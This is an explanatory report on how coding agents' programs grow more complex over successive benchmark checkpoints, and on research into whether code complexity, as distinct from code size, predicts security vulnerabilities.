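One shared helper function could have replaced all seven pairs of branches, and the agent never wrote one.

Different models add complexity in different ways. In a post about an earlier version of the benchmark, Orlanski wrote that Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code, while GPT-5.3 Codex built too many layers of abstraction. Both still produced "god functions", which are single functions that handle too many tasks.

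No agent passed every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing all the tests at 14.8% of checkpoints. That standard is harsh because it includes the tests from earlier checkpoints, so one early mistake can cause failures for the rest of the problem. GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints when only the new tests at each one were counted.

Later models have made little progress on this. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score under the strict standard, 16.3%, on the leaderboard at Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page (the company helped fund the benchmark). It passed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5. The newer models' average erosion ranges from 0.47 to 0.79, compared with 0.49 to 0.76 for the original 15 models. These averages cover whole runs, so they don't show whether the newer models' code quality declines more slowly.

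### Comparison with human projects

Human-written projects also get messier with age. Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
| Erosion rose | 77% | 53% |
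| Verbosity rose | 75.5% | 68% |

A step is one checkpoint for the agents and one sampled commit for the human projects. The last two rows leave out human projects with fewer than five sampled commits.

The difference in average erosion between agents' programs and human projects is large, regardless of how popular the human projects were. Erosion averaged 0.33 in hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars on GitHub and 0.37 in projects with at least 10,000. Verbosity rose almost as often in human projects as in agents' programs, but it rose faster in the agents' programs.

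However, the agents wrote small command-line tools and web services, while the human projects included scientific libraries and web frameworks with up to two million lines. One more feature barely changes the erosion of a codebase that large. The steps also differ, because a checkpoint adds a batch of features, whereas two sampled commits might be a day or several years apart. The figures are good evidence that agents' programs are more eroded than typical human projects, but much weaker evidence that they erode five times as fast. A fairer test would have human programmers work through the same specifications.

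A high verbosity score can reflect a design choice rather than neglect. Hugging Face's `transformers` library scores 0.45, slightly above the agents' average, because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of AI models.

AI may also have contributed to some of the human code. In 321 repositories with enough commits before and after January 2024, erosion rose by a median of 0.014, about half the typical rise in an agent's program over one checkpoint.

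### Two prompts that asked for better code

Orlanski and colleagues then tried to prevent the decline with better instructions. Their "anti-slop" prompt listed bad habits to avoid, including oversized functions, deep nesting and abnormal error handling. Their "plan-first" prompt had agents plan, write a simple solution, check it and then refactor. It also repeated most of the anti-slop list, so its results don't show the effect of planning alone.

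| Model | Prompt | Erosion | Verbosity | Checkpoints with all tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plain | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | Plain | 0.51 | 0.33 | 10.7% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.28 | 0.24 | 9.2% |
| | Plan-first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 0.49 | 0.32 | 14.8% |
| | Anti-slop | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |
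| | Plan-first | 0.29 | 0.25 | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner code from the first checkpoint. After that, quality generally declined about as fast as it did without them. The exception was GPT-5.4, which produced cleaner code at the end than at the start when given the anti-slop prompt. An agent that starts with a better program but keeps adding to it in the same way will still end up with an eroded program, though it will take longer.

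The cleaner code passed all tests at fewer checkpoints. The share fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and the cost per checkpoint rose by about 12%. But each row of the table comes from a single run. GPT-5.5's drop with the anti-slop prompt is 11 checkpoints out of 196, and GPT-5.4's is only three, which could easily be chance. The plan-first prompt slightly raised the share of checkpoints that passed the core tests, which cover the behaviour the specification explicitly describes.

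### Does erosion make the next change harder?

If complexity makes code harder for an agent to extend, later checkpoints should cost more and the agent should fail more tests. On SlopCodeBench, the average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled between the start and end of a problem, and the pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6% to 35.5%. This resembles the slowdown that He and colleagues saw in projects using Cursor. But later checkpoints may simply be harder tasks, and the agent has more code to read by then.

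Orlanski and colleagues checked how well various measures of a program predicted the next checkpoint's results. Erosion had almost no correlation with the pass rate (−0.02) and a weak one with cost (0.17). The number of lines correlated more strongly with both (−0.21 and 0.50), so size is a confound here too. In Chapados and colleagues' experiment, reducing erosion also had no detectable effect on how many hidden tests the programs passed. In programs this small, then, erosion is a poor predictor of whether the next change will work.

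Other benchmarks start from real projects. *SWE-Milestone*, also known as *EvoClaw* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), splits the histories of seven projects in five programming languages into 98 milestones. Agents scored above 80% when they started each milestone from the developers' code, but none scored more than 38% when they worked through the milestones in a continuous sequence, building on their own earlier work.

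The score combines two measures:

recall = new tests fixed ÷ new tests required,

precision = (new tests fixed + 1) ÷ (new tests fixed + old tests broken + 1).

Recall grew steadily through the sequence, while precision levelled off. This means agents could still add features, but they kept breaking old ones and didn't fix them.

Such damage lowers the score sharply. An average milestone has 17 new tests and 6,218 old ones. An agent that fixes 15 of the new tests but breaks 45 old ones has a recall of 0.88 and a precision of 0.26. Its score is the harmonic mean of the two, 0.40, even though more than 99% of the old tests still pass. So the fall from 80% to 38% doesn't mean that half of the software stopped working.

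Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-CI*, found a similar weakness. Their benchmark has 100 tasks, each of which starts from a real Python project and asks agents to bring it up to a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits further on. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes requirements, and another changes the code. The main measure, EvoScore, gives later rounds more weight:

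EvoScore = Σ γⁱaᵢ ÷ Σ γⁱ.

Here aᵢ is the share of the missing tests that pass after round i (negative if the code is worse than at the start), and γ is at least 1. Suppose one agent scores 0.5, 0.6 and 0.6 over three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. With γ = 1 both get 0.57, but with γ = 2 the first gets 0.59 and the second 0.70. The idea is that an agent that writes maintainable code will do better in later rounds, although a late gain could also come from persistence.

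Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking a test that had passed before. Only two models, both versions of Claude Opus, managed it in more than half.

Chen and colleagues also compared the Maintainability Index of agent and human code on tasks that the agents had solved. All 20 models scored worse than the human developers, despite changing fewer lines. Chen and colleagues infer that the developers used the extra lines to structure the code better. That is plausible, but the developers were also doing work that no test checked, which would add lines too. For single functions, Improta and colleagues found that models scored better than humans because the models' functions were so short.

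### Bugs or bad structure?

An agent's earlier code could make its later changes harder because the code is hard to follow or because it is wrong. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*. They took 100 sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. Agents made the second and third changes twice, once on top of the developers' earlier changes and once on top of their own. The task, the agent and the tests were the same both times, so only the inherited code differed.

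Agents' task completion rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they built on their own code, and the gap appeared in all ten combinations of model and coding system. In two-thirds of cases, though, that code already failed some earlier tests. When it passed all of them and the next task wasn't already done, the disadvantage disappeared, and agents did 2.7 points better on their own code (95% range −0.5 to +6.1).

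This is strong evidence that leftover bugs matter more than awkward structure, at least over a few small changes. The developers' patches typically changed 17 lines, and three changes are too few for much erosion to build up. The code that passed every earlier test may also have been the cleanest code the agents wrote.

A similar experiment found that agents usually did worse when building on agent code, even when that code passed its tests. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the bodies of functions from real projects and had agents write new ones. They kept only the versions that passed the existing tests, then gave agents the same follow-up task on the human code and on the agent code. The agents did worse on the agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, by up to 13.1 points.

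Structural complexity mostly didn't explain which follow-up tasks went wrong, and differences in input validation and error handling explained more. An agent's function can pass every test and still handle an unusual input differently from the original, as Fix B did when the accounts database failed. The difference may appear only when another change depends on it. The human code may also have had an unfair advantage, because it is public and could have been in the models' training data.

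The two experiments therefore gave conflicting results on whether code that passes its tests still hinders agents, but complexity had no large effect in either. Chapados and colleagues expect its effect to grow as agents' codebases reach millions of lines, but nobody has tested this.

Agents did the follow-up work in all of these experiments, and people may find eroded code harder to work with than agents do. In an interview with Snorkel AI, Orlanski described a function with ten if statements and seven levels of nesting, and said that working out what it does takes more effort than rewriting it. Patel and colleagues did not include human programmers because they would have had to recruit many of them.

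## How complexity makes software harder to secure

When agents extended their own programs, complexity had little measurable effect on whether the next change worked. It may matter more for security, because a program can do everything its users want and still let an attacker in. Engineers have argued since the 1970s that complexity creates vulnerabilities and hides them. It can do so in several ways, some of which depend only on how much code there is.

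### Three arguments for simplicity

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for the parts of a computer system that control access. The first, economy of mechanism, is to "keep the design as simple and small as possible."

Their reason is that normal use doesn't reveal errors that allow unauthorized access, because ordinary users don't try to reach things they shouldn't. Somebody therefore has to inspect the protection code line by line, which is practical only if that code is small and simple. By this argument, simplicity matters most in code that decides who gets access to what, such as `can_read`.

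In *A Plea for Simplicity*, Schneier (1999) called complexity the worst enemy of security in whole products and networks. He argued that people can judge a system's security only by analysing it, and that every option, function, interface and interaction gives them more to analyse. Eight on-off settings, for example, allow 256 configurations. Security problems also spread between systems. By 1999, viruses hidden in documents had made Microsoft Word a security concern, and a rogue printer driver could compromise Windows NT.

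Schneier went too far in claiming that testing before release can never uncover a security flaw, since the check for suspended readers revealed one in the original `can_read`. His essay contains no measurements. He was also an executive at a security company and advised businesses to outsource their security to firms with the right expertise.

Security researcher Thomas Dullien offered an economic explanation for this complexity in a 2018 talk at CyCon, a NATO-organised conference. According to Princeton CITP's summary of the talk, *The anomaly of cheap complexity*, a more complex device cost more to build than a simpler one for most of history, but in computing the opposite is often true. Mass production makes general-purpose chips so cheap that a manufacturer saves money by buying a complicated one and programming it to behave like a simple device. The same is true of software, where a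 huge general-purpose operating system is free and a small custom one would be expensive.

Software hides the processor's complexity but doesn't remove it. CyberSecPolitics' *Security, Moore's Law, and Cheap Complexity* (2018), a blog post on the same talk, paraphrases Dullien as saying that software makes a simple machine out of a complex processor, and that exploits unlock the complexity again. For example, a thermostat built on a general-purpose computer normally just controls the heating, but an attacker who takes it over can run whatever they like on it.

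Dullien thought that security had improved greatly over the previous 15 years but that complexity had grown faster. He also said that controlling complexity was the only thing he had seen produce real gains. Both claims are the judgment of an experienced practitioner. He borrowed an image from the novelist Robert Heinlein, of an engineer attaching a bathtub to an electric motor because one was available, and said that such additions take almost no effort in software. Coding agents, which did not exist when he spoke, reduce that effort further.

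### More code, more flaws

The most direct route from complexity to vulnerability is through size. If flaws occur at a steady rate, then

expected flaws = flaws per thousand lines × thousands of lines.

*Less is More* (Azad, Laperdrix and Nikiforakis, 2019) cites a 2004 industry estimate of 1 to 25 bugs per thousand lines of code. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) counts the publicly listed vulnerabilities (CVEs) introduced in four releases of OpenSSL, a library that many websites use to encrypt their traffic.

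| OpenSSL release | Net lines added | Vulnerabilities introduced | Per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9.8 (2005) | 23,174 | 28 | 1.2 |
| 1.0.0 (2010) | 15,510 | 12 | 0.8 |
| 1.0.1 (2012) | 18,766 | 33 | 1.8 |
| 1.0.2 (2015) | 22,236 | 25 | 1.1 |

The overall rate was about 1.2 known vulnerabilities per thousand lines of code. Blessing and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.8 between the size of a release and its number of vulnerabilities, but the figures in the table give only 0.4, and four releases are too few to establish a trend.

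The rate also differs between projects. It was about 0.4 for the Ubuntu operating system and 0.3 for Wireshark, a tool for inspecting network traffic. Some of that difference may come from how thoroughly people search each project for flaws and report them.

At OpenSSL's rate, the expected number of vulnerabilities is 0.002 for the 2 lines that Fix A adds to `can_read` and 0.022 for the 18 lines that Fix B adds. Both numbers are tiny, yet Fix B contains a vulnerability. The rate is an average across all lines, but a line that decides who gets access is much riskier than one that formats a date.

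### More connections and more paths

The number of possible connections between a program's components grows faster than the number of components, and each connection the program uses can be a weak point. When two components exchange data, one may have to check what the other sends.

InformIT's *Design Principles for Security Mechanisms*, a textbook chapter, uses the mail program sendmail as an example. Administrators edited its settings in a text file and then converted, or "froze", them into a binary file that the program read. This created three interfaces, for editing, freezing and reading. If sendmail relied on the freezing step to catch dangerous settings, anyone who could alter the binary file could bypass the check.

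Grouping components limits the number of connections. If twenty components form two groups of ten that communicate through a single interface, they have at most 91 connections (45 within each group and 1 between the groups) instead of 190.

Paths multiply inside a function too, as in McCabe's program with 25 IFs. Ten independent `if` statements in a row allow 1,024 paths, but two tests can cover both outcomes of every `if` when one test takes all ten branches and the other takes none. A coverage tool would then report 100% branch coverage, even though 1,022 paths remained untested. A flaw that appears only when the program takes the third branch and skips the eighth would be on 256 of those paths, and neither test would find it.

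Combinations of branches that deal with unrelated things are mostly harmless. A combination becomes dangerous when one branch changes something another relies on. For example, one branch might mark a request as coming from inside the company, and a later one might skip the login check for internal requests. Each looks reasonable alone, but together they let in anyone who can make a request look internal.

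### Copied checks

Suppose the document service also has a download button, and whoever wrote it copied the access rule instead of calling `can_read`:

```python
def can_download(user, doc):
    return user.id == doc.owner or user.id in doc.readers
```

Fix A stops suspended readers from opening a document, but they can still download it. All four tests pass because they only call `can_read`. If `can_download` had called `can_read`, Fix A would have blocked downloads too.

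The risk that a fix misses a copy grows with the number of copies. If a maintainer has a 90% chance of finding each copy, independently of the others, the chance of fixing all five copies of a rule is 0.9^5, or about 59%. In open-source software, a partial fix can help attackers, because they can learn from it what to look for in the remaining copies. The duplication that Ma and colleagues measured is therefore a security concern whenever the duplicated function contains a check.

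Copying code can also spread a flaw from one project to another. In 2018, developers found a flaw in Symfony, a framework for building websites in the PHP language. Symfony accepted an old header from Microsoft's web server that could override the address in a request. An attacker could ask for a permitted page, get past a firewall that checked the request, and have Symfony treat the request as one for a forbidden page. The vulnerable lines came from another framework, Zend, according to Azad and colleagues. The flaw also affected the website system Drupal, which used Symfony's libraries.

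### Borrowed code

Drupal's exposure came from a dependency, which is outside code that a program needs in order to run. Developers usually install a whole package even if they need only one of its features, so they also take on flaws in the parts they never use.

One example is phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases through a web browser. Version 4.7.0 had 35,739 lines of its own code and another 82,604 in 45 external packages. When Azad and colleagues simulated ordinary use, they found they could remove 38 of those packages entirely.

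Some applications even included packages intended only for developers, which could make a site vulnerable. Some versions of PHPUnit, a popular testing library, had a flaw that let outsiders run commands on a web server if PHPUnit's folder was accessible from the internet.

Unused code can also make a flaw elsewhere more damaging. Some flaws in PHP programs let an attacker create objects from any class in the application. The attacker can then string together pieces of existing code, called gadgets, to run commands or write files. Azad and colleagues found six known gadget chains in the packages of three applications and eliminated all six by removing unused functions.

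Using a library can still be safer than writing a replacement. Blessing and colleagues advise developers not to write their own encryption code, partly because the mathematics isn't the only difficulty. Among vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries, 37% were memory errors and 27% were cryptographic. A coding agent that rewrites a library function avoids the dependency, but the project won't receive the library's later security fixes.

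### How an error lets a suspended user in

Fallbacks are another way complexity can make software vulnerable, because each one needs a decision about what to do when something fails. The following sequence shows how Fix B lets in a suspended reader.

| Time | Event | What happens in `can_read` |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | The accounts database stops responding | Nothing yet |
| 12:01 | The suspended reader opens a document | `is_suspended` raises an error, the `except` branch sets `allowed = True`, and the function stores and returns that answer |
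| 12:02 | The database recovers | Nothing |
| 12:05 | The reader opens the document again | The function returns the stored answer, which is four minutes old, without calling `is_suspended` |
| 12:07 | The reader tries once more | The stored answer has expired, so the function calls `is_suspended` and refuses access |

The database was down for two minutes, but the cache kept access open until 12:06. This assumes the cache held no recent answer for this reader, since a refusal stored at 11:59 would have kept the reader out until 12:04.

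Saltzer and Schroeder warned about both parts of this failure in 1975. They advised designers to make refusal the default, because people quickly notice when a system wrongly refuses access but may never notice when it wrongly grants it. They also advised designers to be sceptical of any proposal to save time by storing the result of an access check, because someone then has to update the stored result whenever a user's rights change.

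Fix A locks out everyone, including owners, while the database is down. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing authorised use as a security violation too, and a programmer might have added Fix B's fallback to avoid such lockouts. For private documents, though, a short outage usually does less harm than letting strangers read them.

### Attack surface is a separate quantity

None of these routes requires a program to have more points where an attacker can send or receive data. The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a formal measure of those points. It covers three kinds of resource: methods (functions that outsiders can reach), channels (connections such as network sockets) and data items (such as files that the program reads or writes). Each resource contributes

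damage potential ÷ attacker's effort.

The measure estimates damage from a method's privileges, a channel's protocol or a data item's type. It estimates effort from the access rights an attacker would need to use the resource. Adding up the contributions gives a separate total for each kind:

attack surface = (total for methods, total for channels, total for data items).

Suppose the document service has a backup command that runs with administrator privileges, which score 6 for damage. Because only staff can use the command, it scores 3 for effort and adds 6 ÷ 3 = 2 to the total for methods. If someone changes a setting to let anyone use it, the effort score falls to 1 and the command adds 6. These scores are invented, and anyone who uses the measure has to choose their own.

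Complexity and attack surface can therefore move separately:

| Change | Complexity | Attack surface |
|---|---|---|
| Replace Fix A with Fix B | Rises from 3 to 9 | Unchanged |
| Open the backup command to everyone by changing a setting | Unchanged | Rises |
| Require a login for a public page | Rises slightly | Falls |
| Delete an unused upload feature | Falls | Falls |

The measure counts ways to reach the program, not flaws in the code behind them. Fix A and Fix B therefore get the same score, although only Fix B lets strangers read documents. Some researchers use "attack surface" more loosely. Azad and colleagues estimate it partly from lines of code, but they acknowledge that some lines contribute more than others. For example, 15% of the files they removed from one application were tests.

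### Experiments that removed code

If extra code makes software less secure, removing it should remove vulnerabilities. Azad and colleagues tested this by removing unused code, a process called debloating, from four PHP applications: phpMyAdmin, MediaWiki (the software behind Wikipedia), the online-shop system Magento and the blogging system WordPress. They simulated users by combining 302 scripted tasks from online tutorials with random clicking, a web crawler and a vulnerability scanner, and recorded which code ran. They then deleted either the files or the individual functions that had never run.

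In one study, deleting unused functions from web applications removed an average of 46.8% of the lines and 50.3% of the cyclomatic complexity. It also removed 27 of the 69 known vulnerabilities that the researchers had located in the code. The share removed ranged from 12 of 20 in phpMyAdmin to 2 of 20 in WordPress, where most of the flaws were in core features such as logging in. Of eight attacks that worked on the original applications, four failed on the reduced versions.

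Blessing and colleagues studied two reduced versions of OpenSSL that people went on to use. Two groups made them after the discovery in 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read servers' private memory. The developers of LibreSSL removed obsolete features and code for unusual systems. Google's developers removed much more to make BoringSSL because it only had to serve Google's own products. People later found 59 other vulnerabilities in OpenSSL that dated from before the split. Of these, 15 did not affect LibreSSL and 24 did not affect BoringSSL.

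*Minimalist*, a later study by Jahanshahi, Azad and colleagues, used static analysis to find removable code in 12 versions of four PHP applications. It removed less code than the 2019 study but about the same share of vulnerabilities.

| What was removed | Code removed | Vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| Unused files in four PHP applications | 33% | 19% |
| Unused functions in the same applications | 47% | 39% |
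| Code cut from LibreSSL | 22% | 25% |
| Code cut from BoringSSL | 70% | 41% |
| Code found by static analysis in PHP applications | 18% | 38% |

All five cuts removed vulnerabilities, but not at a constant rate. Blessing and colleagues describe a linear relationship between the amount of code removed and the number of flaws removed, but two versions of one library aren't enough to establish that. The code kept in BoringSSL had about three times as many of the 59 flaws per line as the code removed from it, possibly because people search harder for flaws in widely used code. The count leaves out any new flaws that the two groups introduced in their changes.

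These experiments are good evidence that removing unneeded features improves security. They are much weaker evidence that simpler code is safer at the same size, because size and complexity fell together. They also provide little evidence about surplus code inside functions that people use. `can_read` runs whenever somebody opens a document, so deleting unused functions would not change Fix B. Azad and colleagues avoided deleting unused parts of functions because this changes the functions' logic and is more likely to break the program.

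Removing whole functions can break a program too, if a real user needs one that the simulated users didn't. *AnimateDead* (Azad, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2023) reduces this risk by keeping every action that users can reach from the analysed parts of the application.

Cuts don't necessarily last. By 2020, LibreSSL had grown to about the size that OpenSSL had been when Heartbleed came to light.

### Code that makes software safer

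Better security often requires more code. Heartbleed happened because OpenSSL didn't check how much memory it could read, so fixing it meant adding a check. Fixing the original `can_read` also required more code.

Complexity scores don't distinguish protective code from dangerous code. The first line of Fix B checks for a missing user or document, which adds two decision points but can only refuse access. The exception handler can grant access to anyone, yet it adds only one decision point. A programmer trying to lower the score would therefore gain more by deleting the useful check than the handler.

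Saltzer and Schroeder described their design principles, including simplicity, as warnings, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful review but isn't necessarily wrong. Some of their other principles, such as checking every access or requiring two separate keys for a sensitive action, call for more code. A chapter on secure design from No Starch Press similarly advises accepting complexity only when it adds significant value.

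Isolation is often worth the extra complexity. If a program runs its riskiest parts separately and with few privileges, an attacker who takes over one part can do less damage, and reviewers have fewer privileged parts to audit. But the isolating code can have flaws of its own. According to a post from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, virtualisation (running software inside a simulated computer) is supposed to contain failures, but chip makers added more complicated instructions to support it, and attackers then found ways to exploit them.

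Adding layers of defence involves the same trade-off. If two layers each stop 90% of attacks and fail independently, only 1% of attacks get through both. But if they fail on the same attacks, the second layer adds code without stopping any more attacks. A layer can also work as designed and still fail to protect the application, as in the Symfony flaw, where the firewall checked one address while the application used another.

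Some safeguards work outside the software. Voting machines run on many layers of software and hardware, and an attacker who compromises any one of them may be able to change the count. Princeton CITP therefore recommends counting paper ballots with optical scanners and checking a sample by hand, so that an election doesn't depend on every layer being secure.

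## Whether complexity measures predict vulnerabilities

In most projects that researchers have studied, complex code has more vulnerabilities than simple code. But the link is usually weak, and much of it may exist only because complex files also tend to be long.

### Correlations in real projects

Researchers usually measure the complexity of each part of a finished program, count the vulnerabilities later found in it, and check whether the more complex parts had more of them. Shin and Williams did this for Mozilla's JavaScript engine, which runs code from web pages in the Firefox browser, in *Is Complexity Really the Enemy of Software Security?* (2008). None of their nine complexity measures had a rank correlation above 0.30 with security problems. In a companion paper, they used the measures to predict which functions were vulnerable. Their predictions wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of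 the safe functions but missed more than 79% of the vulnerable ones.

Chowdhury and Zulkernine found a stronger link in 52 Firefox releases over four years. Alenezi and Zarour put the correlation at slightly more than 0.5. *Using Complexity, Coupling, and Cohesion Metrics as Early Indicators of Vulnerabilities*, a Queen's University thesis on Firefox, reports that such correlations stayed stable across several releases. This stability is limited evidence, because consecutive releases share most of their code and so aren't independent tests.

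*Searching for a Needle in a Haystack* (Zimmermann, Nagappan and Williams, 2010) studied a much larger program, Windows Vista, which had more than 40 million lines of code but only 66 publicly listed vulnerabilities by April 2009. The paper compared measurements of each binary (a compiled program file) with the number of vulnerabilities Microsoft had fixed in it.

| Measure of a binary | Rank correlation with vulnerabilities |
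|---|---|
| Number of edits | 0.292 |
| Total lines of code | 0.281 |
| Total cyclomatic complexity | 0.276 |
| Engineers who had worked on it and since left | 0.270 |
| Highest cyclomatic complexity of any part | 0.207 |
| Total coupling between classes | 0.154 |

All of these are small by the usual conventions. Complexity predicted vulnerabilities no better than the number of lines of code did. A binary's total complexity, which grows with its size, was a better predictor than the complexity of its most complex part.

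The link varies between projects too. Walden and colleagues compared complexity with vulnerabilities in 14 PHP web applications, and the correlations differed greatly between applications.

### Predicting which files are vulnerable

The most cited success is *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics* (Shin, Meneely and colleagues, 2011). It studied Firefox and the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel (the core of the operating system), each with more than two million lines of code. A file counted as vulnerable if developers had fixed a vulnerability in it after release.

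The researchers used 28 measures of complexity, churn (how often and how much a file had changed) and developer activity (how many people had worked on a file and what else they had worked on). For Firefox, they trained a statistical model on earlier releases and tested it on later ones, as a real team would have to. They had only one release of the kernel, so they trained on nine-tenths of its files and tested on the rest.

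Two scores describe the results:

recall = vulnerable files flagged ÷ all vulnerable files,

false-positive rate = safe files flagged ÷ all safe files.

Models given measures of complexity, churn and developer activity found over 80% of the known vulnerable files in both projects, with a false-positive rate below 25%. Complexity contributed the least. On the kernel, models that used only complexity missed the researchers' target of 70% recall with a false-positive rate of at most 25% in all 100 attempts. Models that used only churn or only developer activity reached it more than half the time. On Firefox, models that used only the number of times a file had changed reached the target in all 80 attempts.

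On Firefox, models based on complexity flagged 76% to 86% of the vulnerable files, but the files they flagged contained 74% to 85% of all the code. Compared with picking files at random, the models reduced reviewers' reading by at most 7%, and in the worst case increased it by 3%.

Other researchers have also found better predictors. Jimenez, Papadakis and Le Traon repeated the main methods on the Linux kernel in *Vulnerability Prediction Models*. *Vulnerability Prediction Based on Weighted Software Network for Secure Software Building* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2019) reports that software metrics predicted vulnerabilities less well in that study than either the words in the code or the functions and files that the code used. Meneely and Williams found that kernel files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability as files changed by fewer.

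### What 80% and 25% mean in practice

A model that finds 80% of vulnerable files with a 25% false-positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms, because most files are safe. In a project with 10,000 files, 3% of them vulnerable, the model would correctly flag 240 files and wrongly flag 2,425, so only about 9% of the flagged files would be vulnerable.

| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
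| Flagged | 240 | 2,425 | 2,665 |
| Not flagged | 60 | 7,275 | 7,335 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

The share of flagged files that are really vulnerable is called precision:

precision = 240 ÷ 2,665 ≈ 9%.

About ten of every eleven flagged files are false alarms. The false-positive rate would have to fall from 25% to about 2.5%, at the same recall, for half of the flagged files to be vulnerable.

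*Can Fault Prediction Models and Metrics be Used for Vulnerability Prediction?* (Shin and Williams, 2010) studied Firefox 2.0, in which 363 of 11,051 files were vulnerable. A model combining complexity, churn and past faults found 84% of the vulnerable files by flagging 23% of all files, and 12% of the flagged files were vulnerable. In the larger study with Meneely, fewer than 1.4% of all files and fewer than 5% of flagged files were vulnerable. One Firefox release had about 2,640 flagged files. Shin and colleagues noted that a single engineer inspecting one file a day would need more than seven years to finish them.

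A model with 9% precision is still three times better than picking files at random, so it can help a team decide which files to check first, but it's a poor basis for calling a particular file insecure.

The models in the Vista study flagged few binaries. In the best cases, about two-thirds of those were vulnerable, but no group of measures found more than about a fifth of the vulnerable binaries. *Challenges with Applying Vulnerability Prediction Models* (Herzig and Murphy, 2015) reports a similar result for two releases of Windows, with a precision of about 75% and a recall of about 20%. Many binaries had more than a million lines, too many to inspect. When the researchers predicted vulnerabilities in individual source files instead, precision fell below 50% and recall stayed below 20%. Microsoft's product teams had adopted models that predict ordinary defects, but not models that predict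 vulnerabilities.

Some published results look far better because of how the researchers built the test. Wei and colleagues report an average precision of 87% on Firefox 43, but they tested on a sample with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe classes (units of code that group data with functions). In the whole browser, 616 of 6,835 classes were vulnerable. If the model kept the same recall of 85% and false-positive rate of 13% there, its precision would be about 39%.

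### The size confound

Suppose a project has one flaw in every hundred lines, and branching makes no difference at all.

| File | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 1 |
| C | 500 | 60 | 5 |
| D | 500 | 90 | 5 |
| E | 1,000 | 130 | 10 |
| F | 1,000 | 190 | 10 |

Across all six files, the rank correlation between complexity and flaws is 0.96, because longer files have more of both. Among files of equal length, complexity does not predict the number of flaws. B is twice as complex as A but has no more flaws, and the same is true of D compared with C and F compared with E.

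Real projects rarely have enough files of exactly the same length, so researchers use a **partial correlation**, which estimates how closely two things would agree if a third stayed constant:

adjusted correlation = (r₁ − r₂r₃) ÷ √[(1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²)].

Here r₁ is the correlation between complexity and vulnerabilities, r₂ between complexity and size, and r₃ between size and vulnerabilities. For Vista, r₁ is 0.276 and r₃ is 0.281. The adjusted correlation would be only 0.06 if r₂ were 0.9, and 0.12 if r₂ were 0.7. Researchers disagree about how closely cyclomatic complexity follows length. Several found a strong linear relationship, while Landman and colleagues concluded that the relationship was too weak to make the complexity score redundant.

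With r₂ at 0.9, holding complexity constant would also cut the correlation between size and vulnerabilities, from 0.281 to 0.08. When two measures are this closely correlated, the data can show that one adds little to the other, but not which one causes the flaws. Size is the better choice for prediction mainly because it is easier to count.

Evidence that size confounds complexity measures first came from studies of ordinary faults. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) recounts that El Emam and colleagues tested a standard set of measures for object-oriented code in 2001. Most lost their association with faults once the researchers held class size constant, so they were "effectively a proxy for size". Gil and Lalouche later found that the more closely a measure followed size, the better it predicted. Improta and colleagues' results for single functions,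 whether written by humans or AI, fit the same pattern.

The Firefox 2.0 study gives averages that allow a rough check of whether complexity measures predict vulnerabilities. In the table, "neutral" files are those with no reported faults or vulnerabilities. Most of the vulnerable files also had ordinary faults.

| Average per file | Neutral | Faulty | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 136 | 480 | 867 |
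| Total cyclomatic complexity | 30 | 136 | 250 |
| Complexity per 100 lines | 22 | 28 | 29 |
| Changes in the previous year | 1 | 10 | 25 |

Vulnerable files were about eight times as complex as neutral ones, but they were also more than six times as long. Per line, they were only about 30% more complex than neutral files, and hardly different from files with ordinary faults. The 30% difference may not mean much, because the study included header files, which contain mostly declarations and few branches.

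The same study shows how much models depend on long files. The 23% of files that its model flagged contained 60% of the code.

### Signs that size isn't everything

Some results are harder to explain by size alone. Blessing and colleagues compared the average complexity of several projects with the number of known vulnerabilities per thousand added lines, a rate that accounts for size.

| Project | Average cyclomatic complexity | Vulnerabilities per thousand lines |
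|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6.5 | 1.19 |
| Mozilla NSS (encryption) | 4.7 | 0.45 |
| Ubuntu Linux (operating system) | 4.3 | 0.40 |
| Wireshark (network analysis) | 2.9 | 0.29 |

The four projects rank in the same order in both columns. With only four projects, that would happen by chance one time in 24. The two encryption libraries also serve a different purpose from the other two projects and attract more attention from security researchers. The pattern does not hold within OpenSSL, where average complexity stayed between 6.7 and 6.9 in the four releases described earlier, although the highest vulnerability rate was more than twice the lowest.

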